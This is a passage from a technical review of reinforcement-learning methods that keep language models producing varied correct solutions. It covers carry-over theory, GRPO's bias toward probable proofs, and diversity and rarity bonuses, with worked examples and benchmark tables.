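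The saving is large only when carry-over is nearly complete. The first term is still 5,000 at $\rho=0.5$ and 1,000 at $\rho=0.9$. In the earlier example of a training run, each question gets 320 tries, which have a 3% chance of including a correct one without carry-over. $\rho$ would have to be about 0.97 for the expected wait to fit within 320 tries.

Unlike a language model, the bandit learner draws untried traces with equal probability. For a language model, $p$ is better understood as the probability that a sampled solution is correct than as the share of all possible texts that are correct.

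### Is the carry-over real?

Unlike most bandit theorems, which make assumptions about the task, this one makes an assumption about the learner. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this is unconventional but consider it suitable for modelling how a language model generalises. As a result, the theorem cannot be used to predict which questions a bonus will help with, because that depends on $\rho$, which they do not measure.

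Their training results suggest that $\rho$ is above zero. A model almost never writes the same long trace twice, so a penalty on one trace can change later answers only by affecting other traces. UCB-Con, their bonus with a constant baseline, covered more distinct answers during training than GRPO, which would be hard to explain if penalties did not carry over between traces.

A plausible reason for it is that solutions with the same wrong answer may share an error, so discouraging one could discourage the others too. *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared pairs of wrong solutions to the same problem. On 94% of problems, two solutions with the same wrong answer were more likely to share a basic logical error than two with different wrong answers. But the comparison shows only which pairs were more likely to share an error, so it gives little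 indication of whether $\rho$ is closer to 0.5 or 0.99.

Hu and colleagues came close to the bandit setting by training small models on a single question, with one solution per update and the raw reward in place of an advantage. On one grade-school problem, a one-billion-parameter Llama model went from about 10% correct to 100% in around 200 updates. It could have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible traces, so learning from some must have changed the probabilities of others. But with rewards of 1 and 0, the model learned only from correct solutions, whereas the bandit model depends on learning that carries over from rejected traces to other wrong ones. When the researchers changed the rewards to 0 for correct and −1 for wrong, so that the models could learn only from rejection, training diverged and test accuracy dropped sharply. UCB-Con's penalties are much weaker, but the result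 suggests that relying on exclusion alone is risky.

In a real network, exclusion can also push down the probability of correct traces, which never happens in the bandit. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured this in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. For each question, they applied one GRPO update to a fresh copy of the model and checked how the probability of the correct solutions changed. On some questions it barely rose, and on others it fell. When they removed the penalties on wrong solutions, the gains were several times larger on many of these questions. The wrong solutions that caused the problem were often nearly right, or right but in the wrong format, so they shared many steps with the correct ones.

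*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) gives a similar analysis for models that use tools. It finds that the damage grows when the wrong solution resembles a correct one, and when the model had assigned the wrong solution a low probability.

In the worked example, such leakage would quickly erase the benefit. If excluding 99% of the wrong traces also removed half of the 100 correct ones, the wait after all the wrong answers had appeared would double to about 200 tries. If it removed 90 of them, the wait would be about 1,000. Penalties are still useful, however. Deng and colleagues found that removing them entirely lowered average benchmark performance by 1.3%. Their method keeps the penalties but weakens them on the tokens where they most harm correct solutions.

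### Assumptions on the task instead

Other theoretical work gets its carry-over from the structure of the task, and there it is harder to avoid heavy sampling when good responses are rare. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) assumes that a fixed set of $d$ features is enough to describe the best policy. The number of reward checks needed for deliberate exploration then depends on $d$ and not on how rare good responses are. But any algorithm in this framework must still draw about as many samples from the model as it would take to find a good response by chance, up to a limit set by the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

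This distinction matters for mathematics problems, where generating a long solution takes far more compute than checking an answer. The bandit model counts only pulls, so the learner can skip excluded traces without adding to the count. A language model has no list of traces to exclude from, and it usually has to generate a solution to find out which answer it reaches.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, assume instead that some parameter setting favours each correct token over every alternative by a margin $\gamma$. If the starting model gives the correct response with probability $\alpha$, training needs roughly $(1/\alpha+1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$ reward checks to reduce the error to $\varepsilon$. Under that assumption, no method can do much better in the worst case. At $\alpha=0.0001$, the first term is again 10,000, before the division by $\gamma^2$.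 If the starting model does hardly better than random guessing, the number of checks can grow exponentially with the length of the response. These results are consistent with the soft bound, but they show how much its favourable result depends on assuming a large $\rho$.

### New answers, other questions and variety

The UCB rule in a bandit makes the learner seek out arms it has never tried. Song and colleagues remark that their separate search phase could therefore happen naturally under the rule. This does not carry over to a language model, because the model cannot deliberately choose an answer it has never produced. The bonus applies only to sampled solutions, so until the right answer appears, training can only make familiar answers less likely.

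The probability that this frees helps only if some of it goes to the right answer. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 90% of the time, other wrong answers 9.99% of the time and the right answer 0.01% of the time. If training eliminated the dominant answer and the rest grew in proportion, the right answer would become ten times as likely, at 0.1%. But they may not grow in proportion, and most of the freed probability could go to the next most common wrong answer.

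The bandit also treats each question separately, whereas in real training the narrowing on solved questions spreads to unsolved ones. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports interference in the other direction too, where learning hard questions can extend what a model can solve but make it forget easy ones. Carry-over within a question and interference between questions both arise because all traces share the same parameters. A network may not be able to increase carry-over without also increasing interference, whereas a bandit can have $\rho=0.99$ with no interference.

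The same paper finds that a model's internal representations change little during training. If so, $\rho$ probably depends mainly on which solutions the starting model represents as similar, and a better bonus formula would do little to raise it.

Finally, low regret requires high accuracy but not variety. After the search phase, the learner in these theorems keeps one trace per answer, and once it has identified the best answer, it mostly repeats that answer's trace. If factoring and drawing a graph both solve a question, a learner that always factors has the same regret as one that alternates between them. The theorems therefore give a reason to expect counting answers to raise pass@1 when carry-over is strong, but no reason to expect a second correct strategy to survive.

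## Extra reward for correct solutions the model finds unlikely

When a question has one right answer, counting answers cannot distinguish between two correct solutions, but comparing their probabilities might. In the earlier example, the model factors in 20% of its samples and draws a graph in 2%, so the text of a graph solution tends to be less probable. Extra reward for improbable solutions could therefore help keep the model using the graph method, and limiting that reward to solutions the verifier accepts avoids rewarding improbable mistakes. Effective entropy works on the same principle, though it favours improbable correct solutions only slightly.

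### Which solutions GRPO leaves behind

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, studied the problem in formal theorem proving. Their model writes proofs in Lean, where a computer checks every step, so a lucky guess at the conclusion earns no reward. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT on about 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each, and held out 200 more for testing. Training with GRPO raised pass@k for $k$ up to about 16, but at the largest values of $k$, up to 512, the trained model did worse than the starting model.

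Problems that the model often solves leave almost no room to improve pass@$k$ at large $k$. Suppose the model solves a problem once in 512 attempts, and training multiplies this chance by 1.2, roughly what clipping allows in one update. Pass@1 barely changes, while pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%. To improve pass@$k$, training has to raise the probability of solutions that the model finds about once in $k$ attempts.

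GRPO mostly fails to reinforce correct solutions that the model finds unlikely. For the first 800 training theorems, He et al. ranked the sampled proofs by their probability under the starting model and checked which correct ones had become more likely by the end of training. Correct proofs that started out more probable had become more likely more often, and the least probable ones almost never had. They call this rank bias.

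Uneven sampling alone does not explain rank bias, because the model had sampled these rare proofs and GRPO had reinforced them. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) model training as maximising reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. They prove that a correct trace is more likely to gain probability if it was more probable to begin with, because it is more likely to have been sampled. They also prove that when all the correct traces are known, each gains in proportion to its starting probability. This second result alone does not imply narrowing. If factoring rises from 20% to 60%, drawing a graph rises from 2% to 6%, and factoring is still ten times as likely. In this theory, every correct trace sampled in training becomes more likely, so rank bias must have another cause.

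He et al. suspect that the optimiser causes the bias. Interference from training on other theorems is another possible cause, because they compared the models before and after hundreds of such updates. They also found the bias in a tiny network that chose among 128 actions, so it is not specific to language.

### The unlikeliness reward

Their remedy ranks the solutions in a group by probability under the current model and reduces the reward of the more probable correct ones:

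$$r_i=R_i\left(1-\beta_{\text{rank}}\,\frac{G-\text{rank}_i}{G}\right)$$

Here $R_i$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, $\beta_{\text{rank}}$ is 0.25, and $\text{rank}_i$ runs from 0 for the most probable of the $G$ solutions to $G-1$ for the least probable. (The paper is inconsistent about whether ranks start at 0 or 1, but it makes little difference.)

In a group of eight where the correct solutions have ranks 0 and 6, their rewards are 0.75 and 0.94. GRPO's normalisation turns these into advantages of +1.46 and +1.97, where both would otherwise have been +1.73. The rarer solution gets 35% more weight, which is a modest increase if the model samples the other method ten times as often.

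When only one solution is correct, the extra reward has no effect. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels any rescaling of a single nonzero reward, so the solution's advantage is +2.65 whatever its rank.

The effect is much stronger when most of the group is correct. Suppose 31 of 32 proofs are correct and the wrong one is the least probable. The average reward is 0.84, but the most probable proof gets only 0.75. The twelve most probable proofs all have negative advantages, so the update makes them less likely even though they are correct. In a group like this, correctness does not determine the direction of the update for each sample, although He and colleagues write that it still does. They do skip groups in which every proof is correct, where the ranking would be the only signal.

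These negative advantages may be why the method works. The number of unique proofs per training step fell at first and then recovered, whereas it kept falling in the other runs. He et al. suggest that penalizing dominant proofs lets rarer ones reappear. However, the number of unique proofs is weak evidence of varied strategies, because renaming a variable is enough to make a proof count as unique.

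### Theorem-proving results

The model saw each theorem only once, so the number it solved during training also measures how well it handled new problems.

| Training | Theorems solved, of 9,600 |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO, stronger KL penalty, two updates per batch | 8,008 |
| Unlikeliness reward, stronger KL penalty, one update per batch | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward, stronger KL penalty, two updates per batch | 8,065 |

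The best run solved 205 more theorems than GRPO. A stronger KL penalty and a second update on each batch accounted for 148 of these, and adding the unlikeliness reward accounted for the other 57. The second update helps because the first pushes many probable proofs to the clipping limit, so the second acts mainly on the rest. It also lengthens each training step from roughly 190 seconds to about 260, while ranking the proofs for the reward adds almost no time.

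On the held-out theorems, the reward substantially improved pass@k at large $k$ and slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2. The stronger KL penalty alone prevented the decline but brought little improvement over the starting model.

He and colleagues then trained a model on 11,000 theorems and compared it with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL. Their model's pass@128 was 50.6% on the miniF2F benchmark, compared with 51.2% for DeepSeek-Prover, and 88.8% on their own held-out theorems, compared with 87.5%. These results show that the recipe is competitive, but they don't isolate the effect of the bonus because the two models were trained on different data.

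Lean is also a favourable setting for rewarding rarity. Almost all the proofs fitted within 512 tokens, and He and colleagues leave open whether the method would help models that reason at length. Lean also checks every step of a proof, whereas a verifier that checks only a final number may accept a rare solution that is right by chance. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that GRPO already gives its largest advantages to correct solutions in groups with few successes, even if the model reached the answer by chance. A rarity bonus could further increase the reward for such solutions. If four solutions are sound and a fifth gets the right number through two errors that cancel out, the fifth may well be the least probable and so earn the highest reward.

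### Solutions that a group never contains

No bonus can reward a solution that the model did not sample. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group changes the model while containing no example of a rare correct method. Let $\mu$ be the probability that a solution is correct and $\tau$ the probability that it is correct and uses the rare method. For a group of $N$ samples, the probability of such a miss is

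$$(1-\tau)^N-(\mu-\tau)^N-(1-\mu)^N$$

The first term is the chance that the rare method does not appear. The other two remove the cases in which the whole group is correct or the whole group is wrong, because GRPO makes no update in those cases. With factoring at 20% and graphs at 2%, $\mu=0.22$ and $\tau=0.02$.

| Group size | Chance of an update that misses the graph method |
|---|---|
| 2 | 31% |
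| 8 | 71% |
| 32 | 52% |
| 128 | 8% |

The risk peaks at about 11 samples for these numbers, close to the group sizes that many researchers use. Smaller groups often contain only wrong answers and so cause no update, while larger groups usually include a graph solution.

When a sampled group contains no correct graph solutions, training can make them less likely, because raising the probability of the sampled factoring solutions lowers the probability of everything else. Plyusov and colleagues simulated this with 128,000 possible actions, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of correct actions rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a small subset of them.

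### Down-weighting questions the model usually solves

The trainer cannot see which correct solutions are missing, so F-GRPO uses the group's success rate as a rough guide. If $X$ of $N$ solutions are correct, it multiplies every advantage in the group by

$$g=\left(1-\frac XN\right)^{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=0.5$, which Plyusov and colleagues recommend trying first, a group with two correct solutions out of eight has a weight of 0.87, so its advantages shrink from +1.73 and −0.58 to +1.50 and −0.50. With seven correct, the weight is 0.35.

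Let $p$ be the model's chance of solving a question. In large groups, the GRPO update given at the start multiplies the ordinary gradient $\nabla_\theta p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 3.0 at $p=1/8$, 2.0 at $p=1/2$ and 10 at $p=0.99$. It therefore amplifies the gradient most on questions the model almost always or almost never solves. Setting $\gamma=0.5$ cancels the factor $1-p$ and leaves $1/\sqrt p$, which is 2.8, 1.4 and 1.0 at the same values of $p$. GRPO then no longer amplifies the gradient on nearly solved questions.

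F-GRPO does not use the probability of individual solutions, so factoring still receives ten times as much reinforcement as drawing a graph. Like pass@k training, it shifts training effort between questions. This slows the narrowing of the model's solutions to easy questions but does not favour the rarer ones.

Plyusov and colleagues compared it with several alternatives on Qwen2.5-7B, using groups of eight. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

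| Method | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.9 | 70.5 |
| GRPO | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| GRPO, lower learning rate | 37.8 | 69.2 |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 37.8 | 69.5 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 37.2 | 72.0 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 37.1 | 69.1 |
| Differential smoothing | 37.7 | 73.8 |
| F-GRPO | 38.6 | 70.3 |

F-GRPO had the best pass@1 and raised pass@256 by 6.2 points over GRPO. But lowering the learning rate alone, to match the average reduction in advantage size, gave 5.1 of those points. The lower learning rate, the entropy bonus, the unlikeliness reward and F-GRPO all reached a pass@256 of 69% to 70%, just below the starting model. The simplest explanation is that they all reduce how far training moves the model, and that this matters more here than which solutions they favour. F-GRPO's lead in pass@1 is harder to explain by smaller changes to the model.

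Group size also had a large effect. Plain GRPO scored 75.0% on pass@256 with groups of two and 70.1% with groups of 32, so groups of eight did worst, which is consistent with the formula. With groups of two, however, pass@1 was only 36.2%.

The weight also raised pass@256 in all nine combinations of three models and three training algorithms, by 3.9 points on average, without lowering average pass@1 in mathematics.

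F-GRPO can also help when a question has only one accepted solution. Plyusov and colleagues trained a small model on mazes with one accepted sequence of moves each. With groups of eight, F-GRPO raised pass@1 from 72.2% to 83.4% and pass@256 from 73.4% to 84.0%. The models trained with and without F-GRPO both gave nearly the same result on every attempt at a maze, so the gain came from solving more mazes rather than from keeping several solutions to each.

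Some evidence also suggests that F-GRPO produces more varied correct solutions than GRPO. GPT-5.1 rated how much the mathematical strategies differed within sets of eight correct solutions, on a scale from 0 to 3. F-GRPO scored higher than GRPO on all four benchmarks tested, with 0.69 against 0.59 on the largest, which had 147 usable problems. Two of the others had fewer than ten. A separate test used the five least probable correct solutions from the starting model for each of 97 questions. On 77 questions, those five made up a larger share of the total probability of known correct solutions under F-GRPO than under GRPO. Neither test included the model with the lower learning rate, which might also have kept more of the starting model's variety.

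### Treating wrong solutions the opposite way

Gai and colleagues' differential smoothing, which had the highest pass@256 in the table, subtracts $\gamma_p\log\pi(y_i\mid x)$ from the advantage of a correct solution and adds $\gamma_n\log\pi(y_i\mid x)$ to that of a wrong one. Training therefore favours correct solutions the model finds unlikely and discourages unlikely wrong ones. For Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, they used $\gamma_p=0.03$ and $\gamma_n=0.01$. With these values, a correct solution with a log-probability of −30 gains 0.9 and one at −40 gains 1.2, while wrong solutions at the same levels lose 0.3 and 0.4.

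In one comparison, GRPO fell 3.8 points below the starting model at pass@8192, while differential smoothing stayed 1.6 points above it. Gai and colleagues found that the unlikeliness reward succeeded on some tasks but failed on mathematical reasoning. They attribute the failure to its lack of pressure towards correctness among wrong solutions.

Their experiments also help explain why the entropy bonus has had mixed results. It changed pass@8 by −9.0% on logic puzzles with an average of 1.5 distinct correct solutions, by −6.0% on mathematics problems with 3.7, and by +1.0% and +3.4% on two versions of Countdown with 6.5 and 15.7. The bonus did better on tasks with more correct solutions, which makes sense because uncertainty does less harm when more of the alternatives are correct, but four tasks are too few to establish a rule.

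*CoRPO* (2025) cites related evidence that only penalising wrong solutions improves pass@k at all values of $k$, while only reinforcing correct ones reduces diversity. If so, positive reinforcement itself may cause some of the loss of variety that these bonuses are meant to reverse. Relying on penalties also carries a risk, since Hu and colleagues saw training diverge when their models could learn only from rejection.

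### A yardstick that does not move

The unlikeliness reward ranks solutions with the model being trained, so what counts as rare changes during training. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, use a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning instead. They score a trace by its 100 most surprising tokens:

$$s_i=\frac1{100}\sum_{t\in\text{top }100}-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})$$

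Each correct trace then gets a bonus of $0.1\,z_i$, where $z_i$ is the number of standard deviations its score is above the mean for correct traces in the group, limited to between −2 and 2. Suppose three correct traces score 4.0, 4.1 and 4.5 nats. The mean is 4.2 and the standard deviation is 0.22, so the bonuses are about −0.09, −0.05 and +0.14.

With only two correct traces, the bonuses are always equal in size and opposite in sign, whether the traces differ by a whole method or by a few odd words. If all eight traces are correct and otherwise earn equal rewards, the bonus determines the entire update, and the more ordinary traces get negative advantages. The factor of 0.1 doesn't shrink this update, because the training algorithm, GSPO (a relative of GRPO), divides by the group's standard deviation. Maniparambil and colleagues describe the bonus as at most 20% of the main reward, but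 this limit applies only before normalisation.

They chose the 100 most surprising tokens in each trace because traces run to about 25,000 tokens, most of them predictable. Within one question, the average surprise per token varied by only 0.024 nats between traces, compared with 0.28 for the top 100. They argue that the smaller spread would make the bonus negligible, but its size should not matter because they divide by it. The better argument for the top 100 is that a few surprising tokens are more likely to reflect real decisions than an average over mostly routine text.

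They prefer a frozen reference because a moving one could weaken the signal as the model changes. Freezing the reference keeps the target stable but removes a useful correction. Suppose training takes the graph method from 2% to 90% of solutions. A bonus based on the current model would now reward factoring, since it has become the rare method, and so encourage a balance among the methods the model currently uses. The frozen model still assigns graph solutions a low probability, so a bonus based on it would keep rewarding them and encourage further departure from the starting model's habits.

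### From puzzles to hard mathematics

Maniparambil and colleagues trained OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT on four kinds of logic puzzle and no mathematics problems. They first fine-tuned it on correct puzzle solutions from a stronger model, then applied GSPO with or without the bonus. They tested the models on the 100 problems of OlymMATH-Hard.

| Stage | pass@1 (%) | pass@32 (%) | Hypothesising, per trace | Backtracking, per trace |
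|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.5 | 16 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| After fine-tuning on puzzles | 2.7 | 23 | 2.02 | 0.41 |
| After plain GSPO | 2.8 | 29 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| After GSPO with the bonus | 3.2 | 36 | 1.20 | 0.41 |

The last two columns come from a classifier that labels each passage of a trace as one of nine kinds of step, such as computing, checking, or backtracking (rejecting an idea and going back). Fine-tuning introduced hypothesising and backtracking, plain reinforcement learning removed most of both, and the bonus brought back all of the backtracking and part of the hypothesising. The longest unbroken run of setting up, computing and checking rose from 3.2 steps to 6.6 with plain reinforcement learning, and was 4.1 with the bonus.

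The seven-point lead in pass@32 may be due to chance. Each model had only one full training run. Both models solved 20 of the problems, the bonus model alone solved 16, plain GSPO alone solved 9, and neither solved the other 55. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 would occur about 23% of the time. The bonus model was only 1.3 points ahead on AIME 2025 and was 2 points behind on OlymMATH's easier problems. On the training puzzles, it did better on two kinds and worse on two, with a drop from 79.5% to 46.0% on one.

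The link between backtracking and the extra solutions is weaker still. On the 16 problems that only the bonus model solved, the researchers searched for attempts that contained an idea the model tried and then abandoned. They found none in 512 attempts by the plain model and 11 in 512 by the bonus model. Those 11 were 3 of the bonus model's 24 successes and 8 of its 488 failures. The rate is about eight times higher among successes, but most successes had no abandoned idea.

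Two traces that the researchers reproduce show how different backtracking can be. In one, the model changed strategy while minimising an expression in three variables. It first assumed that all three were equal and got 784, then found that this was not a true minimum and solved the full system of equations to reach the correct $241+44\sqrt{30}$, about 482. In the other, it computed the angle between two lines with the same method as the plain model. It backtracked three times but changed only its interpretation of the problem, concluding that the answer should be the acute angle.

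Maniparambil and colleagues also compared the novelty bonus with entropy bonuses in a smaller pilot, which used two kinds of puzzle and shorter traces. The novelty bonus and a plain entropy bonus both peaked at a pass@32 of 28.0% on OlymMATH-Hard. The entropy run peaked after five steps and then degraded, while the novelty run stayed stable through step 20. Two versions of Cheng and colleagues' method, which adds entropy to the advantage, reached 17.0% and 14.0%. The pilot had no plain GSPO run at the same scale, so how much either bonus contributed is unknown. They did not run the entropy bonus at full scale.

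### Odd wording and missing successes

Low probability is only an indirect sign of a different strategy. As in the calculation for effective entropy, choosing the graph over factoring lowers a trace's log-probability by 2.3 nats. Replacing a word that the model would write 90% of the time with one it would write 10% of the time lowers it by 2.2 nats, so two such replacements lower it more than the change of method does.

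Suppose wording alone makes log-probabilities vary with a standard deviation of 5 nats within each method. A random graph solution is then less probable than a random factoring solution only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Because the model samples factoring far more often, the rarest text in a group will usually be an oddly worded factoring solution. Averaging the most surprising tokens does not remove this problem, since strange words are among them. Length also distorts the ranking when it uses the probability of the whole trace, as it did for effective entropy. Tuyls and colleagues avoid text probability by scoring novelty from the model's hidden states.

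These methods also offer little help on questions that the model almost never solves. The unlikeliness reward, F-GRPO's weight and the frozen-reference bonus have no effect if no solution in the group is correct, and the unlikeliness reward and the frozen-reference bonus need at least two correct solutions. At a success rate of 1%, only about one in 370 groups of eight contains that many. With He and colleagues' groups of 32, the share is still only 4%.

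When every solution is wrong, differential smoothing penalises the least probable attempts most. A bonus for new answers would tend to favour unusual attempts instead, in the hope that one leads to the first success.

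## Group rewards for distinct solution strategies

A trainer can compare the solutions in a group with one another and give more reward to those unlike the rest, instead of inferring from a low probability that a method is unusual. This extends the penalty on repeated final answers to whole lines of reasoning. One reason to do this, according to the overview *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), is that a group of near-identical solutions carries a weak learning signal even when some of them are correct. Deciding whether two solutions are alike is difficult. Researchers have used large language models as judges, smaller trained classifiers, and the distance between embeddings.

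### Sorting a group by strategy

In January 2026, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, proposed Uniqueness-Aware RL. For each question, a language model reads all the sampled solutions together and sorts them into clusters that share a high-level idea. For $x^2-5x+6=0$, two solutions that use the quadratic formula belong together even if one shows more of the working, while factoring into $(x-2)(x-3)$ is a separate strategy. If solution $i$ belongs to a cluster of size $f_i$, its advantage becomes

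$$A_i=\frac{1}{f_i^{\,\alpha}}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\alpha=0$ the formula is GRPO's, and at $\alpha=1$ the members of a cluster divide one solution's advantage among themselves.

DARLING, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, had introduced four months earlier, changes the reward instead:

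$$\tilde r_i=r_i\,d_i,\qquad A_i=\tilde r_i-\mathrm{mean}(\tilde r)$$

Here $d_i$ is the share of the other solutions that a trained classifier classifies as different from solution $i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. DARLING does not divide by the standard deviation.

Suppose a group of eight solutions has five correct ones that use algebra, one correct one that uses geometry, and two wrong ones that guess a pattern from small cases. Uniqueness-Aware RL with $\alpha=1$ puts these in clusters of size 5, 1 and 2. Under DARLING, each algebra solution differs from three of the other seven and gets a reward of $3/7\approx0.43$, the geometry solution differs from all seven and gets 1, and the wrong solutions get 0, so the average reward is 0.39.

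| Method | Each algebra solution | Geometry solution | Each wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Uniqueness-Aware RL, $\alpha=1$ | +0.12 | +0.58 | −0.87 |
| DARLING | +0.04 | +0.61 | −0.39 |

Under GRPO, the algebra solutions together get five times as much reinforcement as the geometry solution. Uniqueness-Aware RL makes the two totals equal. Under DARLING, the algebra total is less than a third of the geometry total.

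The balance is less complete over many groups, because a strategy has to appear in a group to gain anything. Take the earlier model that factors in 20% of its samples and draws a graph in 2%. In groups of eight, Uniqueness-Aware RL with $\alpha=1$ would still reinforce factoring about 6.4 times as much as drawing a graph, compared with 10 times under GRPO. (This assumes that the wrong solutions form clusters of their own.)

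The methods used in the wrong solutions also matter. If both wrong attempts had used algebra, each correct algebra solution would differ from only one of the other seven. DARLING would then give it a reward of 0.14, below the group average of 0.21, and the update would make a correct solution less likely. Uniqueness-Aware RL never reverses the sign of the update in this way, but it gives a wrong solution the full penalty if no other solution uses its method, and only a seventh of that penalty if it belongs to a cluster of seven. First attempts at a new method often fail, so this discourages some of the exploration that Uniqueness-Aware RL is meant to protect.

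### What the judge costs and where it errs

Hu and colleagues use a judge from the same family as the model they train, but much larger (Qwen2.5-72B for a 7B model). The judge reads every solution in the group, which can mean up to 164,000 tokens per question for models allowed up to 20,480 tokens per solution. Further model calls then turn the judge's written explanation into a list of cluster numbers.

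Results are reported as the area under the pass@k curve, which is roughly the average of pass@k over all $k$ up to a limit. With a limit of 64, Qwen2.5-7B trained with this method scored 0.160 on AIME problems, compared with 0.116 under GRPO and 0.131 for the starting model. On the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, it scored 0.138, compared with 0.112 for both GRPO and the starting model. The gains in physics and medicine were below 0.01. Qwen3-8B also did better on Humanity's Last Exam than under DAPO, scoring 0.217 against 0.201. Token entropy stayed higher than under GRPO, although the method does not reward it directly.

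They also checked strategies by hand, which few of these papers do. For 20 hard AIME problems, they collected the methods used in published human solutions, typically three to five write-ups per problem, and counted how many appeared among the correct solutions in 32 samples. The trained model covered more methods than the starting model on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it found all five known methods, while the starting model found two.

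This is encouraging but weak evidence for the clustering. If neither model were better, a 4–0 split would still occur one time in eight. Unlike Fu and colleagues' test of VEPO, the count also did not control for the number of correct solutions. The comparison was with the starting model, so it does not show how plain GRPO would have done.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may sort solutions wrongly. A mistake can change the update substantially. If the judge put one of the five algebra solutions in its own cluster because of unusual notation, that solution's advantage would rise from 0.12 to 0.58.

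DARLING uses less compute by training a classifier on a 4B embedding model. The classifier agreed with the reference labels on 89% of 200 held-out examples, but those labels came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so this figure doesn't measure how often mathematicians would agree. The two methods also define different solutions differently. Uniqueness-Aware RL instructs its judge to ignore differences in sub-steps, while DARLING instructed its labelling model to count two solutions with the same general approach as different if they differ meaningfully in crucial intermediate steps. DARLING therefore also rewards some variations within one strategy.

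### Learning to differ in style

Rewarding a model for producing different solutions encourages it to make them differ in whatever way is easiest. Li and colleagues demonstrated this by replacing their classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appear in no other solution. The table below gives averages over four competition benchmarks for Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Training | pass@1 (%) | pass@128 (%) |
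|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 14.3 | 50.2 |
| GRPO | 23.4 | 53.4 |
| Word-sequence reward | 22.5 | 54.5 |
| DARLING | 26.9 | 61.0 |

Under the word-sequence reward, the model often switched to another language or added remarks about how difficult the problem was. These changes produce rare word sequences without helping to solve the problem. Multiplying the reward by correctness did not prevent this, since a correct solution with a digression in another language is still correct. Correctness gating withholds the bonus from wrong answers, but preventing the model from earning it through stylistic changes requires a measure of difference that ignores style.

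At 14B, DARLING beat GRPO by 1.9 points in pass@1 and 10.2 points in pass@128. At 4B, GRPO kept pass@128 at or above the starting model's level, so DARLING's lead over GRPO there was also an improvement on the starting model.

The method also works without a verifier, using a learned reward model in place of $r_i$. Asked for one shop to try for a leather wallet, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered "Amazon" all four times. After training with DARLING, its four answers were Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again. In this setting, Li and colleagues also tried adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them. The results were similar, so the main advantage of multiplication is that it needs no weight to balance the scales of the two rewards.

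### Grading similarity instead of sorting

A partition treats two solutions as either the same or different. Several methods replace it with a degree of similarity, usually the cosine between two embeddings, which is 1 for identical texts and lower for less similar ones. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DRA-GRPO*, divide each reward by the solution's total similarity to the group, itself included:

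$$\tilde r_i=\frac{r_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{G}s_{ij}}$$

Dividing by the sum is meant to correct for biased sampling. If the model produces one kind of solution five times as often as another, the sum for the more common kind should be about five times as large, so dividing by it should let both kinds contribute equally.

That argument requires similarities close to zero between different strategies, which is unlikely because solutions to the same problem share its numbers and vocabulary. Suppose that solutions in the group of eight have a similarity of 0.9 when they share a strategy and 0.7 when they don't. The sums are then 6.7 for algebra and 5.9 for geometry, so a geometry solution's reward is only 14% larger than an algebra solution's, although the model sampled algebra five times as often. After GRPO's normalisation, the advantages are +0.52 for each algebra solution, +0.83 for geometry and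 −1.72 for each wrong one, so the method favours geometry much less than the partitions do.

Embedding the solutions for DRA-GRPO lengthened a training step from about 84 seconds to 90. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, DRA-GRPO raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 54.8% with GRPO to 56.7%, and from 56.0% with Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the division by the standard deviation, to 58.2%. On the stronger Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the gains were 0.9 and 0.8 points. These differences are small for benchmarks of this size. Two more problems solved out of 30 on AIME 2024 and one more out of 40 on AMC23 account for nearly all of the 1.9-point gain over GRPO.

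In the paper's main example of diversity, one correct solution reads like thinking aloud, with corrections along the way, while another sets out its notation first and checks its calculations at the end. Chen and colleagues describe these as different reasoning structures, but much of the difference is in style. Embeddings respond strongly to style, so a bonus based on them may reward it.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPO*, ask how much the diversity of the whole group depends on each solution. Let $m_j$ be the average similarity of solution $j$ to the other members of a set $S$. The diversity of the set, and the credit for solution $i$, are

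$$D(S)=-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\log(1+m_j),\qquad s_i=D(S)-D(S\setminus\{i\})$$

The trainer adds each solution's credit $s_i$, scaled by $\lambda$, to its GRPO advantage. A redundant solution gets negative credit because removing it makes the remaining set more diverse. Li and colleagues prove that a solution's credit always falls when its similarity to any other solution in the set rises.

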